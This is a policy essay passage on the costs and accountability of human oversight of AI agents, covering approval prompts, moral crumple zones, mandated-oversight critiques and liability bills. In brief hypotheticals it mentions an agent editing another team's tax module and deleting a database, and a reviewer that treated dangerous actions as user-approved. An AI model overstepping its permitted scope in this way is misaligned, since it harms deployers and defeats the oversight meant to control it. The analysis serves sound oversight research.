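Mitchell and colleagues propose about 20 remedies for developers and deployers. They don't estimate the costs, but it is fairly easy to see where most of them would fall.

| Remedy | Who introduces it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor records her own view first, or answers a question such as what would change her mind | Developer | Supervisor, in time and effort on each decision |
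| Limits on what the agent may do without approval | Developer, with the deployer's rules | Deployer, which has to write and update the rules |
| Related actions grouped for one review | Developer | Developer, in design work |
| Machine checks before human review | Developer | Whoever pays for the computing |
| Tracking of review times, and planted errors | Deployer | Supervisor, in privacy; deployer, in staff time |
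| Regular work without AI, and training | Deployer | Deployer, in lost output |
| Breaks, rotations and shared shifts | Deployer | Deployer, in extra staff |
| Reviewers who don't benefit from approval, and no targets for volume | Deployer | Deployer, in slower work and a second person who has to learn the job |

Suppose the shop's developer is paid $60 an hour, makes 20 decisions a day, and spends two minutes recording her own view before each. The recording takes 40 minutes a day, which costs the shop $40. If she takes a paid 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of review, each hour of review costs $72. The shop would pay these amounts for every supervisor, every day.

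Design work costs much more at first but serves every customer. Suppose an agent's developer spends $500,000 on a better way to group actions that saves each of 10,000 supervisors 10 minutes a day. At the same wage, the customers save that much in five working days. But because the savings go to the customers, the developer has a reason to spend the money only if it can charge more or attract new buyers.

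Tracking review times has other problems. Mitchell and colleagues admit that it is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may change their behavior to satisfy the measure. If the shop flags any review shorter than five minutes, a busy reviewer can leave the page open for five minutes. Unlike planted errors, a falling review time also doesn't show whether she is losing concentration or getting better at the job.

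### The moral crumple zone

When one of these measures fails, people often blame a human who had little control over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technical system by taking the blame for its failure.

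One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to a crew with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave less weight to the automation that had left the crew badly prepared. Bainbridge had warned that automation could leave operators unprepared in this way, and Elish adds that the operators then get the blame.

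Blame fell similarly after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case only partly fits Elish's idea because the driver was at fault, but the company had given her a job that decades of research had shown people do badly.

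A developer who approves an agent's command to delete a database could end up in the same position. The log will show that she clicked "yes", but it may not show that this was her fiftieth prompt of the session or that the other 49 were harmless. Elish's argument implies that an investigation should also cover who decided how many prompts she would see, though she may still be responsible.

### When required oversight protects a flawed system

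Ben Green objects to requiring human oversight of government algorithms. His review of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding it at the right times. It also found that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can point to the human as a safeguard. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for a system that they should perhaps never have used.

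Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would also have a chance to review and approve the plan. Public review makes sense for a court or a benefits office but not for an online shop, though the demand for evidence applies to public agencies and companies alike. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is roughly the kind of evidence this would require, and a company that relied on approval prompts would have had to explain why people refused only 13.6% of those commands.

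Tests of this kind go out of date quickly, since a new model may make different mistakes. They could also set a standard that existing human work would fail. An agency that decides cases by hand might have no evidence that its own staff catch errors, so it would be unfair to compare a tested algorithm with a perfect alternative.

### Keeping a named person answerable

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can supervise an agent action by action, but still hold that a human must answer for what it does. Their argument depends on moving oversight to before the agent starts, when the person who deploys it writes down rules, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she owes an account to anyone the agent harms, even if she did nothing wrong.

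Explaining a failure is different from taking the blame for it. If the checkout overcharges a customer, somebody at the shop should explain what happened and why the shop let an agent do the work. A customer who hears only that the software made a mistake has nobody to question. Elish worries mainly about blame and punishment, so a company could in principle address that worry and still have someone explain failures, but in practice the person who has to explain a failure is also the easiest one to punish.

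Baum and colleagues also distinguish four points at which such oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Where to look for responsibility depends on which one failed. In the shop, the developer never told the agent that the tax module belonged to another team, which was a failure of specification. If she had written that rule and the agent had edited the module anyway, it would have been a failure of compliance, and the agent's maker would have borne more responsibility.

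The argument is convincing only where the named person had a chance to take precautions. Often the person who had that chance was the manager who chose the agent, set the deadline and decided how many agents each developer would run, while the developer on duty had little say. A rule that names a human could therefore do some good or just put the blame on someone who had little control, depending on which human it names.

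### Making developers pay for failures

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can shift the burden of oversight without specifying who should watch what. A developer that pays for its agents' failures has a reason to prevent them. It also has a reason to make checking easy for the customer, because it saves money when the customer catches a failure before it does harm. This follows Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places liability on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and the company chooses how to do so.

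The current American example is the SAFE AI Act, a proposal by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency powers against dangerous models. Targeted News Service reports that a discussion draft followed on 2 December. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the bill in the next one.

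According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let a federal agency require AI companies to maintain set levels of meaningful human oversight. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

As described, the liability rule would help the shop's customers more than the shop. Another company would have a clear claim against the developer if an agent broke into its system, but the shop would still depend on its contract and existing law if the agent damaged the shop's own database. Much would also depend on how "unintended" is interpreted. When a user tells an agent to tidy up and it deletes too much, the developer can argue that the user requested the deletion. Auto mode's reviewer made a similar mistake when it treated dangerous actions as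 ones users had agreed to.

Other proposals put the line elsewhere:

- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would impose strict liability, meaning that the developer pays even if it wasn't careless. It would also void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses.
- A second bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. Weak control mechanisms would count towards a finding that the model was defective.
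- The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate in June 2025, goes the other way. PYMNTS reports that it would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, provided the developers publish key details of the model. The professional would then have better information but also more of the loss.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a broader rule, the revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury or damaged property without proving carelessness. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a wrong refund.

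### Users control part of the risk

The main objection to putting all the liability on developers is that users also affect what goes wrong. They choose the task, write the instructions, grant access to the database and decide whether to review the result. A user who knows the developer will pay for every failure has less reason to do any of this carefully.

Suppose each job causes an average of $5 of damage to third parties, and the law requires someone to compensate them. Faults in the agent cause $3 of it, which the developer could prevent by spending $1. Vague instructions cause the other $2, which the user could prevent with 50 cents' worth of effort.

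| Who pays for the damage | Developer prevents its share? | User prevents hers? | Damage left per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays all | No | Yes | $3 |
| Developer pays all | Yes | No | $2 |
| Each pays half | Yes | Yes | $0 |

In this example, both take care as long as the developer's share is between a third and three-quarters. The right split varies with the task, and a legislature is unlikely to know it in advance. Courts could instead ask who was careless in each case, but they would need records showing whether the agent or the instruction was at fault. The developer may hold those records. The Institute for Law & AI warns that applying existing law to AI could penalise the wrong actors and leave victims without compensation.

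Some American proposals address the liability of both those who build AI and those who use it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models when someone misuses them.

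Under shared liability, the developer's share depends partly on what counts as carelessness by the user. If a court treats an approval as proof that the user accepted the risk, a developer can lower its share by having the agent ask for more approvals, which she will read less carefully. A ban on liability waivers wouldn't prevent this, because an approval can be evidence against her without being a waiver. A court could avoid the problem by asking whether a reasonable person, shown the same prompt after the same number of harmless ones, would have noticed the danger.
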